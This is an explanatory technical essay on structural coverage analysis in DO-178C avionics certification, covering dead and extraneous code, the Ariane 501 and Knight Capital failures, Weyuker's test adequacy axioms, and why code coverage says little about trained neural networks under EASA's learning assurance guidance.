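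Deactivated code is the one explanation that a team can't really adopt at the end of a project. According to Pothon, DO-178C requires developers to identify such code when they plan the project, design a mechanism that prevents it from running inadvertently, and develop the code like the rest of the software. For the freighter option, testers can set the pin, run the tests for the freighter's requirements, and measure coverage in that configuration. For code that no configuration should run, like the arctangent function, DO-178C permits a lower software level or less verification. The evidence must then come from the mechanism that keeps the code from running.

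### What a compiler can remove

Compilers also remove code, through dead-code elimination. The compiler looks for instructions that cannot run, or whose results are never used, and omits them from the object code to make the program smaller or faster. It may do so only if the program's behavior stays the same.

Certification uses a different rule for removing code. A compiler has to keep the maintenance-switch line because it changes what the program does, but the developers have to remove or justify the line because no requirement calls for it. A compiler can't identify unwanted features like this because it has no access to the requirements.

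The compiler can also delete code that the developers need. Radiation sometimes flips a bit in an aircraft computer's memory, and a programmer might guard against this by storing the number 1 and checking shortly afterward that it is still 1. The check can never fail under the rules of the programming language, so the compiler may remove it unless the programmer has marked the variable as one that can change unexpectedly. The source code would not show that the check had been removed.

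Even when the compiler removes the right code, developers need to know about it. *Detect and remove code that has no effect or is never executed*, a rule for C programmers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, says that such code typically results from a coding error. For example, the programmer who wrote the 300-foot branch presumably wanted something to happen below 300 feet, and silently removing the branch does not show anyone what that was. NASA also advises against relying on the compiler, because the code remains in the source that engineers have to maintain.

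It would help if a tool could simply list all unreachable code, but no tool can do this for every program. Suppose someone wrote a function `cannot_run` that took any program and any line in it, and always answered correctly whether that line could never run. We could then write this program:

```
if cannot_run(this_program, alarm_line) then
   sound_alarm;                  -- the alarm line
end if;
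```

If `cannot_run` returns yes, the program runs the alarm line, so the answer was wrong. If it returns no, the program ends without running the line, so the answer was wrong again. So no version of `cannot_run` can always be right. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

Strictly speaking, this applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real flight computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle try them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Unreachable code can be hard to identify even in small programs. For example, a branch that runs only when x³ + y³ = z³ for positive whole numbers x, y and z can run on a machine whose 32-bit numbers start again from zero when they get too large, even though no two positive whole numbers have cubes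 that add up to a third cube. It runs for x = 2048, y = 1 and z = 1, because 2048³ is 2³³, which the machine stores as 0.

Engineers combine two imperfect methods to find unreachable code. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can prove that some code is unreachable but misses other unreachable code. Coverage analysis finds all the code the tests didn't run, including a lot that better tests would have reached. AdaCore considers coverage the only way to detect most unreachable code, but warns that a gap may simply mean the tests are incomplete. Someone therefore has to read the uncovered code to determine whether it is unreachable or just untested.

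### Ariane 501 and Knight Capital

Neither of the following programs went through DO-178C certification, but their failures show what code without a purpose can do.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. That July, the inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. One of the software's functions aligned the unit on the launch pad. It gave meaningful results only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 did not need this, but on the earlier Ariane 4 it had let engineers restart a countdown that had stopped at the last moment without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more.

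Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor, so a number in the alignment function grew too large to convert to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Nothing handled the error, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

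Coverage analysis would probably have found nothing wrong with this function. It was needed on the launch pad, so it had requirements and ordinary tests would have run it, but it served no purpose after lift-off. A coverage report records that a statement ran, but not during which phase of flight or how large the values were. The board found that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, and that the unit's requirements did not include the trajectory. It recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and, more generally, running only the software needed in flight.

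Coverage analysis would have had a much better chance at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, the firm stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. Power Peg split a large order into small ones and stopped sending them once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not test Power Peg again.

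In July 2012 Knight prepared to replace Power Peg with a new function, reusing the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new software on one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, orders with the flag reached that server and started the old function, which no longer stopped once an order was filled. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the other seven servers, so the old function began to run there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

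In DO-178C's terms, Power Peg was extraneous but not dead. At any time between 2003 and 2012, a coverage analysis of the tests for Knight's current requirements should have listed it as code that never ran. Analyzing the new software in July 2012 would not have helped, because Knight had removed Power Peg from it. By then the danger was in a copy of the old version that nobody meant to keep using. Coverage analysis applies only to the version analyzed, so engineers need other controls to ensure that this version is the one that runs.

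### From full coverage to "no unintended function"

When a team has resolved every gap, it would like to conclude that the software contains no unintended function. Written out in full, the argument for this has four premises:

1. The requirements describe everything the software should do, including everything that safety depends on.
2. Requirements-based tests have shown that the software meets every requirement.
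3. Those tests exercised all the code to the degree that its software level demands, apart from code whose absence from the tests the team has justified.
4. Any unintended function must be somewhere in the code, and a test that exercised that code would have revealed it.

DO-178C does not set out this argument. Holloway notes that the document mentions only one purpose for structural coverage analysis, which is to judge how thorough the requirements-based tests were. The supporting material adds two more, which are to provide evidence that the team verified the code structure to the required degree and to help show that there are no unintended functions. RTCA's rationale, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, concludes only that testing and coverage together give greater confidence that there are no unintended functions. This caution is justified because every premise of the argument above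 is open to objection.

Coverage cannot show that the requirements are complete, because it can't measure code that doesn't exist. If nobody thought about what the horn should do when both altimeters fail, there may be no requirement, test or code for that case, and the coverage report will still show 100%. Missing code can also lead to unintended functions, because a program without a check for failed altimeters will still do something when they fail, and it may be something nobody wanted.

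DO-178C leaves this problem to the system safety process. Holloway and Graydon's first two observations are that the standard relies on that process and on the system requirements it helps to produce. This reliance can be misplaced. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to one faulty sensor. Investigators criticized the assumptions behind MCAS's design, including its dependence on a single sensor. Coverage analysis could not have corrected those assumptions, because it starts from requirements that already contain them.

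The premise that the code meets every requirement is false when incorrect code passes its test by luck, as `y * y` did for the doubling requirement. Coverage analysis can't catch this error, because the test has already run the line.

Untested combinations also remain when every element of the code has run. Consider two consecutive lines in the routine that records average altitudes:

```
if self_test then readings := 0; end if;
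if log_due then average := total / readings; end if;
```

One test has `self_test` true and `log_due` false, and another has the opposite. Together they run every statement and make each decision both true and false. Each decision has only one condition, so the tests also achieve MC/DC. But the program divides by zero when both variables are true, which neither test covers. With 20 such decisions in a row, two tests can still be enough for full coverage, but there are over a million combinations of outcomes.

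Data flow criteria, which Hayhurst and colleagues describe, can catch this fault. They trace values from the code that assigns them to the code that uses them. One of them, all-uses, would require a test in which the zero from the first line reaches the division in the second. DO-178B's coverage objectives included no explicit data flow criterion, and the coupling objective concerns connections between components, not between two lines inside one component.

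The amount of coverage DO-178C requires also rests more on judgment than on a demonstration that it is enough. Holloway reports that, in the official rationale, statement coverage at Level C was simply "deemed satisfactory." For Level A, the committee wanted developers to explore every logical expression fully but recognized that this was impractical. As a compromise, it adopted MC/DC, a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programs had applied to software.

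The weakest premise is probably that exercising the code would reveal an unintended function in it. RTCA tries to strengthen this premise in its supporting material by counting code as exercised only if the tester has run it and compared its behavior with the requirement it traces to. That works well when an unintended function has its own branch, like the maintenance switch, but less well when it shares code with an intended function.

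Suppose the program looks up the horn's loudness in a table with `loudness := table(mode)`, and the entry for mode 7 is zero by mistake. A single test in any other mode covers the statement completely, but the horn is still silent in mode 7 because the unintended function is in the data. DO-178C addresses some cases of this kind. It calls a separately loaded table or database a parameter data item and, as Pothon explains, has an objective for checking that the values are correct and that the file contains nothing unintended. A second objective is to confirm that this verification was complete. These objectives are necessary because coverage of the code is not sufficient.

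The premises therefore support the claim that the program is unlikely to contain a substantial piece of code that nobody asked for and nobody examined, but they do not establish that no unintended function remains. The Knight Capital case suggests that the more limited claim is still valuable.

It is harder to say whether this is enough for safety. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error, and took this as strong evidence that the standard's implicit reasoning was adequate. But the record reflects everything that makes aircraft safe, so we can't tell from it how much coverage analysis contributed. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has a good safety record but still conclude that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" should mean.

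### What a proof must replace

One place where RTCA had to spell out what coverage is for is DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. These are mathematical techniques for proving that a program has a certain property. Tests try some inputs, whereas a proof can apply to all of them. If developers verify software by proof instead of by testing, there may be no test runs in which to measure coverage, so DO-333 lists what they have to show in its place:

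- The analysis covers each requirement completely, and the developers have verified every assumption on which a proof depends.
- The set of requirements is complete for the intended function. It specifies an output for every input condition, and for every output, the input conditions that should produce it.
- Data flows only where the requirements intend, so that no output depends on an input that should not affect it.
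- The developers have looked for extraneous code, including dead code, and for deactivated code.

The method must also be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware behaves as expected.

Most of the objections above correspond to something on this list. A proof that covers all inputs would find the division by zero and the silent horn in mode 7. The data flow condition would expose the maintenance switch, because the horn depends on an input that no requirement mentions. Someone checking the requirements for completeness should notice that they don't specify what happens when both altimeters fail, but this check would not catch requirements that specify the wrong output for an input.

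The unreachable 300-foot branch, by contrast, has no effect on any output, so a proof about what the program does is equally valid with or without it. Developers have to look for it separately, by examining the code.

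## Extensional and structure-dependent measures of test adequacy

Removing the 300-foot branch from the horn program doesn't change what the program does, but it changes the coverage report, because the branch contains a line that no test can run. Some measures of test adequacy depend on a program's structure, and others depend only on its behavior. This difference determines which kinds of unwanted code a measure can reveal.

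The extension of a program is the function it computes, which pairs each possible input with its output. For example, `2 * y` and `y + y` are different code with the same extension. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, calls two programs equivalent if they give the same output for every input. If one crashes or runs forever on some input, the other must also give no output for it.

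Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which inputs are compared. The University of Maryland's *Properties of Criteria*, a set of lecture notes on Weyuker's work, compares programs only on inputs for which the specification defines an output. Under that definition, the two stop-light programs are equivalent if the specification leaves out failed lights. They are not equivalent under Weyuker's definition, because their outputs differ when all three lights are off.

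A measure of test adequacy is extensional if any given set of tests gets the same score on any two programs with the same extension, and structure-dependent if the score can differ. Statement coverage and MC/DC are structure-dependent. The distinction also applies to neural networks. In the three-neuron network described earlier, doubling the first neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight 3 in the last neuron changes h₁ but leaves the output y the same for every input.

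### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker proposed eight properties, which she called axioms, that any reasonable adequacy criterion based on a program's code should have. Five of them matter here:

- Applicability: for every program, there is an adequate set of tests.
- Non-exhaustive applicability: for at least one program, a set of tests that omits some inputs is adequate.
- Monotonicity: an adequate set of tests stays adequate when somebody adds more tests.
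- Inadequate empty set: running no tests is never adequate.
- Antiextensionality: there are two equivalent programs and a set of tests that is adequate for one of them but not for the other.

The axiom about the empty set holds even for a program that has been proved correct. Weyuker takes adequacy to describe how well a program has been tested, not whether it is correct. She also points out that "proved" programs have often turned out to contain errors.

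If a monotonic criterion also required the program to pass all its tests, only a completely correct program could count as adequately tested. If a program is wrong for some input and has an adequate test set, adding that input must leave the set adequate, by monotonicity. But the program now fails a test, so the set cannot be adequate. Weyuker therefore leaves correctness out of adequacy, and a program can have 100% coverage and a failing test at the same time.

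Statement coverage and branch coverage both violate the applicability axiom, because no set of tests can run the 300-foot branch. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) fixes this problem for a related group of criteria by counting only the elements that some input can reach, but someone still has to work out which elements those are.

One of Weyuker's examples shows what antiextensionality means in practice. It uses path coverage, which requires the tests to take every route through a program:

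```
if x <= 1 then x := -x; else x := 1 - x; end if;
if x = -1 then x := 1; else x := x + 1; end if;
```

There are four routes, and the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 take one each, so these four tests are adequate for the program. If we change the first condition to `x <= 0`, only the input 1 takes a different route, and the result is still 1, so the two programs are equivalent. However, no set of tests is adequate for the changed program, because no input can take the `then` part of both lines: x would have to be both 1 and at most 0.

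Weyuker justifies the axiom by saying that program-based criteria depend by definition on the implementation, so two programs that compute the same function need not require the same tests. This is close to circular, since anyone who thinks only the function matters would already reject program-based criteria. A better reason is that testers don't know in advance which function a program computes. Suppose one programmer doubles y with `2 * y`, and another uses one method for values below 1,000 and a different one for the rest. If both got it right, the programs are equivalent, but the second programmer had more opportunities to make a mistake. Testing only y = 2 doesn't run the second programmer's code for large values, so it can't reveal a mistake there.

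### Objections to the axioms

Zweben and Gourlay (1989), in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*, questioned whether Weyuker's properties were fundamental enough to be axioms and whether she had stated them precisely. They reanalyzed the criteria she had assessed, using more consistent definitions, and found that the criteria tended to do better. Weyuker rejected their arguments in the reply.

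Several of the axioms are also very weak. Antiextensionality, for example, requires only that one suitable pair of programs exist. By 1991, Weyuker had added three more properties, bringing the total to eleven. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, found that some of them depended on others, largely because of five "very weak existential properties". By modifying three properties, they reduced the eleven to seven.

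The Maryland notes contain an absurd criterion that shows how weak the original axioms are. It assigns each program a unique number and counts a set of tests as adequate for a program if the set includes that number as an input. Every program therefore has an adequate set with only one test, an adequate set stays adequate when tests are added, and the empty set is never adequate. The criterion is also antiextensional, because equivalent programs have different numbers. It satisfies all five axioms above, although it has nothing to do with finding errors.

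Weyuker's second paper on the subject, *The evaluation of program-based software test data adequacy criteria* (1988), added axioms to exclude unsuitable criteria. One is that renaming a program's variables must not change which tests are adequate. Another is that adequate tests must run every statement that can run, which rules out the absurd criterion even if the numbering is changed to ignore variable names.

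*Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of the field, reports that critics also doubted the axioms could help anyone choose between criteria, because the axioms fail to distinguish most of them. This criticism seems right. Antiextensionality usefully describes a class of measures, but it is no evidence that those measures are better at finding faults.

### One decision written as two

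A programmer can split the horn's decision, (A or B) and C, into two statements:

```
gear_unlocked := left_unlocked or right_unlocked;
horn_on := gear_unlocked and below_500_feet;
```

The extension is the same as before. Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*, used a pair of programs with this structure to show that MC/DC can still differ. They considered these four tests:

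| Test (A, B, C) | `gear_unlocked` | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| TFF | true | silent |
| FTF | true | silent |
| FFT | false | silent |
| TTT | true | sounds |

In the first statement, TFF and FFT show the effect of A, and FTF and FFT show the effect of B. In the second, TTT and FFT show the effect of `gear_unlocked`, and TTT and TFF show the effect of C. The tests therefore achieve full MC/DC on the split version.

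The tests do not achieve MC/DC on the single expression. The horn is silent in both TFF and FFT, so this pair no longer shows that A matters. Showing that would require a test in which the aircraft is low and only the left leg is unlocked, and there isn't one. The same goes for B and the right leg. The tests still show the effect of C, but only under the masking form of MC/DC. Rajan and colleagues report the result as 33% MC/DC, though they note that there is no standard way to count partial coverage.

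In the split version, a change in A counts once it reaches `gear_unlocked`, even if the altitude then keeps it from reaching the horn.

Suppose the programmer types `and` instead of `or` in the first statement. The horn no longer sounds when only one leg is unlocked, but all four tests still pass. On this faulty code they leave one gap in MC/DC, because no test has `gear_unlocked` true above 500 feet. The tester can close the gap by adding TTF, but that test also passes, because the horn is correctly silent, so coverage is complete and the fault remains undetected. If the programmer makes the same mistake in the single expression, MC/DC requires the test FTT. The horn should sound in that test but doesn't, so the tester finds the fault.

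Gay and colleagues tested how much this matters in real software by making two equivalent versions of each of the four Rockwell Collins avionics systems described earlier. The simple version stores nearly every intermediate result in its own variable. The complex version substitutes most of these results into larger expressions, which reduced the number of expressions in the first cockpit display from 576 to 28. They generated tests for MC/DC on each version, then ran the simple version's tests on the complex one. The table gives medians for an oracle that checked only the outputs.

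| System | Tests for simple version | Tests for complex version | MC/DC of simple version's tests on complex version | Faults found by simple version's tests on complex version | Faults found by complex version's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display 1 | 27 | 450 | 13.1% | 0.8% | 67.8% |
| Cockpit display 2 | 69 | 250 | 53.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 68 | 334 | 32.0% | 29.4% | 85.6% |
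| Flight guidance, lateral | 28 | 63 | 67.7% | 48.6% | 74.9% |

Tests that achieved the maximum possible MC/DC on the simple version achieved 13% to 68% of the maximum on the complex one. In all four systems, they also found fewer of the deliberately inserted faults than the tests for the complex version did. The complex versions had two to seventeen times as many tests, so some of the difference in faults found is probably due to the number of tests rather than what each one checks.

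Tests for the complex versions lost almost no coverage when run on the simple versions. They achieved complete MC/DC on three systems and 99.3% on the fourth, the lateral flight guidance. One of the gaps there was a condition that could not affect any outcome where the program used it, so Gay and colleagues classed it as dead code. Tests built for the simple version had covered this condition, so measuring coverage only on that version would not have revealed that it had no effect.

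Antiextensionality allows equivalent programs to need different tests, but the best reason for it doesn't justify a difference this large. A programmer can mistype `or` just as easily in a short statement as in a long one, so splitting the decision makes full coverage easier to achieve without making the mistake less likely. Gay and colleagues warn that this gives developers an economic incentive to "cheat", and recommend measuring MC/DC on the complex version. Developers can also lower the standard unintentionally by adding intermediate variables, which often make a program easier to read.

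### Measures that ignore the code

Rewriting the program cannot improve an extensional measure, and the simplest such measures depend only on the test inputs. For the horn, one would be the share of altitude bands in which the tester has tried at least one value. Zhu and colleagues call a criterion interface-based if it uses only the type and range of the inputs. Requirements coverage analysis does not involve the code either.

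These measures are limited because they give the same tests the same score on every program that accepts those inputs, including one that never sounds the horn. Only the outputs give any information about the program.

Somebody also has to decide which inputs are worth covering. In Weyuker's example, a company tests a text formatter assuming that only secretaries will use it, for letters and reports. If the testers skip the features that secretaries don't need, a manager might later give the "adequately tested" program to programmers who do need them. Weyuker prefers to leave expected use out of the adequacy criterion. If testers rely on it, she suggests adding it to the specification and telling users which features remain untested.

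The second kind of extensional measure also depends on the outputs. Weyuker proposed in 1983 that tests have explored a program's behavior well enough if somebody can work out what the program does in general from the test inputs and outputs. *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing* (Fraser and Walkinshaw, 2012) illustrates this with a program that classifies people by body mass index (BMI). The program should call a BMI from 18.5 up to 25 "normal", but the programmer typed 21 instead of 25. Five tests, one for each category, take every branch and path. They all get the right answers because none has a BMI between 21 and 25. Nobody could work out the category boundaries from those five results.

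Early versions of the idea required an exact model of the program, which usually takes far too many tests. Walkinshaw made it more practical with a framework from machine learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The procedure has four steps:

1. A test generator draws a set of inputs, A, from a fixed probability distribution, and the tester runs the program on them.
2. A learning program builds a model from the inputs and outputs, such as a decision tree that predicts the BMI category.
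3. The generator draws a second set, B, from the same distribution, and the tester compares the model's predictions with the program's actual outputs.
4. If the share of wrong predictions is below a chosen limit ε, set A counts as approximately adequate.

The tester can repeat the procedure to see how reliable the generator is. If at least a fraction 1 − δ of its test sets pass, where δ is another small number chosen in advance, its tests are "probably approximately adequate". If the generator and learning program stay the same, the result depends only on the function the program under test computes, so the measure is extensional.

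A program can be wrong even if the model of it is good. The model of the faulty BMI program would put the boundary near 21, which accurately describes what the program does. But a set of tests that locates the boundary there is likely to include some people with a BMI between 21 and 25, and the oracle would show that the program put them in the wrong category.

Rare behavior is a bigger problem. Suppose the horn's loudness should always be 10, but one of the 65,536 possible values of a configuration code makes it 0. A model that always predicts 10 is wrong for only 0.0015% of codes. If the generator picks codes at random and ε is 1%, the tests will almost certainly count as adequate even though none of them triggered the failure. The model is approximately correct, but it leaves out the behavior that the tester most needs to know about.

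Fraser and Walkinshaw recognize that sampling can miss behavior that depends on very specific inputs. They therefore require statement or branch coverage first, because tests cannot measure the behavior of code they never run. In their experiments on Java programs, the combined method produced tests that found significantly more defects. But the combined measure is structure-dependent, because two equivalent programs can have different branches.

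### Finding dead and extraneous code

No extensional measure can detect dead code. The horn program has the same extension with or without the 300-foot branch, so by definition every extensional measure gives both versions the same score. Even if the tester ran every possible input, the two versions would give identical results.

This matters, even though code that cannot run cannot do anything wrong, because people reuse parts of programs. Another of Weyuker's examples is a sorting routine inside a program that only gives it lists that are already sorted. Testing the program on every possible input would never test the routine on unsorted lists, which a different program might need it to sort.

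Extraneous code that can run, by contrast, changes the extension. The horn program with the maintenance switch gives a different output from one without it whenever the switch silences a horn that should sound. A measure based only on inputs still cannot distinguish the two programs, and a measure that uses outputs can do so only if a test turns the switch on while the horn should be sounding. Test results give the function's outputs only for the inputs tried, so they cannot reveal a difference that occurs only on other inputs.

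A tester can easily find a switch by listing the inputs and trying each one in both positions. The configuration code that silences the horn is much harder to find, because 1,000 tests with randomly chosen codes have only about a 1.5% chance of including it.

Structural coverage can reveal the problem without such luck. Suppose the programmer wrote

```
loudness := 10;
if code = 40961 then loudness := 0; end if;
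```

After a single test with any other code, the coverage report shows that `loudness := 0` has not run. The analyst can find the trigger code in the preceding line of the program, so nobody needs to know it in advance.

The programmer could also have stored the loudness values in a table with a 0 for code 40,961, like the faulty entry for mode 7 in the earlier example. This version has the same extension, but a single test with any code achieves full coverage. Structural coverage can therefore help testers find an unintended function without knowing its trigger, but only if the programmer happened to write separate program code for that function.

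## Why code coverage says little about a trained network, and what certification guidance asks instead

A trained network has almost no separate code for any of the things it does. Engineers call the program that runs it inference code, and for the three-neuron network described earlier they could write it like this:

```
for i in 1 .. 2 loop
   sum := bias(i);
   for j in 1 .. 2 loop
      sum := sum + weight(i, j) * x(j);
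   end loop;
   if sum > 0 then h(i) := sum; else h(i) := 0; end if;
end loop;
y := out_bias + out_weight(1) * h(1) + out_weight(2) * h(2);
```

A single test with the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 runs every statement. The sum is 2 for the first neuron, so the program takes the `then` part, and −1 for the second, so it takes the `else` part. Each decision has only one condition, so this test achieves statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. Many programmers would write ReLU as `max(sum, 0)`, in which case any input would achieve the same coverage.

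The same loop can run a layer of two neurons or two thousand, so a bigger network mostly needs bigger arrays rather than more code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, draws on experience at the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins. It confirms that one test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network, so the usual coverage measures no longer distinguish good testing from bad.

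The coverage result doesn't depend on what the network has learned, either. If training had given the last neuron a weight of −3 instead of 3, the same test would still give 100% coverage, although the output would change from 6.5 to −5.5. Like the table of loudness values in the horn program, the weights are data, and running the code that reads them doesn't check whether their values are right.

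### Trivial or intractable

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) claims that full MC/DC of a network is trivial if the activation function is tanh and intractable if it is ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. It applies the same formula to every input, so there is no decision to cover.

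They state this in a single sentence and don't derive it, but counting shows what is probably behind it. Every ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so the two in the first layer of the example have four combinations. In each of these, the whole network reduces to a different simple formula:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Example input (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 5x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | (1, 2) |
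| active | inactive | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5 | (2, 1) |
| inactive | active | 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2.5 | (−2, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | 0.5 | (0, 0) |

A programmer could write these formulas as four branches of an `if` statement. That program would give the same output as the loop for every input, but full coverage would take four tests instead of one. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, and a layer of 64 has 2⁶⁴, which is too many to test in practice. Testing every input to a routine that reads two 32-bit numbers would take the same number of tests.

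Some combinations may be impossible. With two inputs, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a line in the plane. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 1,024 combinations can never occur. This doesn't help much with a camera image, which has thousands of inputs. When a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, all the combinations are usually possible if the inputs can take any value. In deeper layers, even finding out which combinations are possible can be very hard.

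MC/DC is not always intractable for a neural network. It treats each decision separately, so it does not require all these combinations. If a tester counts each neuron's ReLU as its own decision, every neuron has to be active in one test and inactive in another, and a handful of tests may achieve this for most neurons. The same network may therefore need one test, a few tests or more tests than anyone could run, depending on how it is written as a program. MC/DC also varied a lot between equivalent versions of the avionics systems, but that code at least reflected how a programmer had thought about the problem.

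### Where the completeness argument fails

Full coverage supports the claim that software has "no unintended function" only if the requirements are complete, tests show that the software meets them, and a test would reveal anything unintended in the code. For a neural network, full coverage is so easy to achieve that it is not evidence of anything, and the other three conditions are also doubtful.

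The developers of a network that finds the runway in camera images can require it to succeed in 99% of images, but they can't write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a runway. Labeled examples have to supply that part of the specification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) states that the specification now has to include the data and the learning process as well as the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that it may be difficult to describe the behavior of such systems fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones.

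A requirement of 99% also changes what a failed test means. In conventional software, somebody must resolve every failed test. A network tested on 10,000 images can fail on 100 and still meet the requirement, even if a systematic fault causes 40 of those failures at the same airport at dusk.

Individual weights can't be traced to requirements, as the training example showed, and Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people can't interpret them either. DO-178C's definition of extraneous code includes data that traces to no requirement, so, read literally, it might cover every weight in the network. Developers can avoid this conclusion by tracing the weights as a set to the requirement for the whole network. But that link is equally valid for a weight that helps find runways and for one that contributes to unwanted behavior.

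Cheng and colleagues argue that covering a condition in ordinary code, such as `below_500_feet`, also covers a situation that somebody thought worth distinguishing. But nobody can give a neuron a meaning in advance, so engineers can only try to work out afterward what it responds to. Cheng and colleagues therefore doubt that criteria based on a network's internal structure will bring direct benefits. Their argument is good, although they had some interest in its conclusion because they were proposing a rival criterion based on inputs.

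The last premise fails completely for a neural network. Suppose the runway network has learned to mistake a straight, wet road at dusk for a runway. Coverage analysis exposed the maintenance switch in the horn program because `horn_on := false` had never run. The network has no such line for the road, because it does the same multiplications and additions as for a real runway, with different numbers. If no test image shows a wet road at dusk, the coverage report still has no gap that would prompt an analyst to ask about roads.

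### What coverage still does for the inference software

Structural coverage remains useful for the code around the network. In the runway system, this code scales the images, handles missing frames, rejects impossible outputs and perhaps switches to a second camera. Tests with ordinary images may never run some of it, much as no test of the HETE-2 satellite had fully run the switch to its backup magnetometer.

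To check the arithmetic, comparing the program's output with the original network's is more useful than measuring coverage. If the programmer types `1 .. 1` as the range of the inner loop, the program ignores x₂. The test with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 still gives full coverage, but the comparison reveals the mistake, because the program outputs 3.5 and the original network, running on the computer that trained it, outputs 6.5.

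In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024), EASA asks developers to write the inference software under its existing software guidance, which in practice usually means DO-178C and its coverage objectives. EASA expects that this guidance may need additions, for instance on memory management, and that graphics processors will need new hardware guidance. Developers must also verify that the network on the aircraft's computer keeps the properties of the trained one, for example by checking that both give the same results on the same test data.

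Developers have to record a description of the trained model before implementing it. Reviewers can then trace a weight in the aircraft's software to the same weight in that description and check the code against it. They can't trace the weight any further, because the description doesn't explain why it has that value.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept machine learning only in systems where it involves no items at design assurance levels A or B. These levels apply to individual items of software or hardware and correspond to the software levels. Under this limit, the stricter kinds of coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC, would not apply even to the code around the network.

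### EASA's learning assurance

In April 2021, EUROCAE and the engineering standards organization SAE published a joint list of concerns about AI in aircraft. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes the list as an analysis of how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI in aircraft. EASA was already working on an alternative with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software based on machine learning.

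*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped development process that came out of two joint projects by EASA and Daedalean. It replaces the V that engineers often use to draw conventional development, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The two low points of the W are training the network and implementing it on the aircraft's computer. Developers verify each stage separately, because a well-trained network can lose accuracy when it is converted for different hardware. An independent check of the data and the learning process completes the W.

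EASA's concept paper turns this process into numbered objectives under the name learning assurance. The aim is to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen before. Many of the objectives have a close relative in DO-178C:

| DO-178C | EASA's learning assurance |
|---|---|
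| Tests cover every requirement | The same |
| All tests come from requirements | Tests from requirements, plus "adversarial" cases that no requirement calls for |
| Tests cover the structure of the code | Test data cover the whole operational design domain |
| Safety engineers receive the derived requirements | The same, including those that arise from choices about data and training |
| Developers control deactivated code | Developers deactivate the unused functions of a ready-made model |

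The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of conditions the system is designed for. The ODD parameters for the runway network might include time of day, weather, distance to the runway and blur from vibration.

Much of the work concerns data. Developers need separate data sets for training, for choosing between candidate networks (validation) and for the final test. In safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. All three sets must be complete, meaning that they include examples from every part of the ODD, and representative, meaning that the examples follow the right distribution. EASA suggests methods for checking both, such as dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the examples in each, but it expects that completeness will have to be assessed case by case, with a lot of expert judgment.

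EASA also asks for a generalization bound, which limits how far the network's error in service could differ from its error during development. One classic bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is less than

√[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the chosen family of networks is. Suppose d is 100,000, N is a million and δ is 1%. The bound is then about 0.55, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong on half of all inputs. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require over 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests using bounds calculated from a large test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity.

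Even a very tight bound would describe only the average error. A network can be excellent on average and still be wrong every time on one rare kind of image, just as the model missed the one code that silenced the horn.

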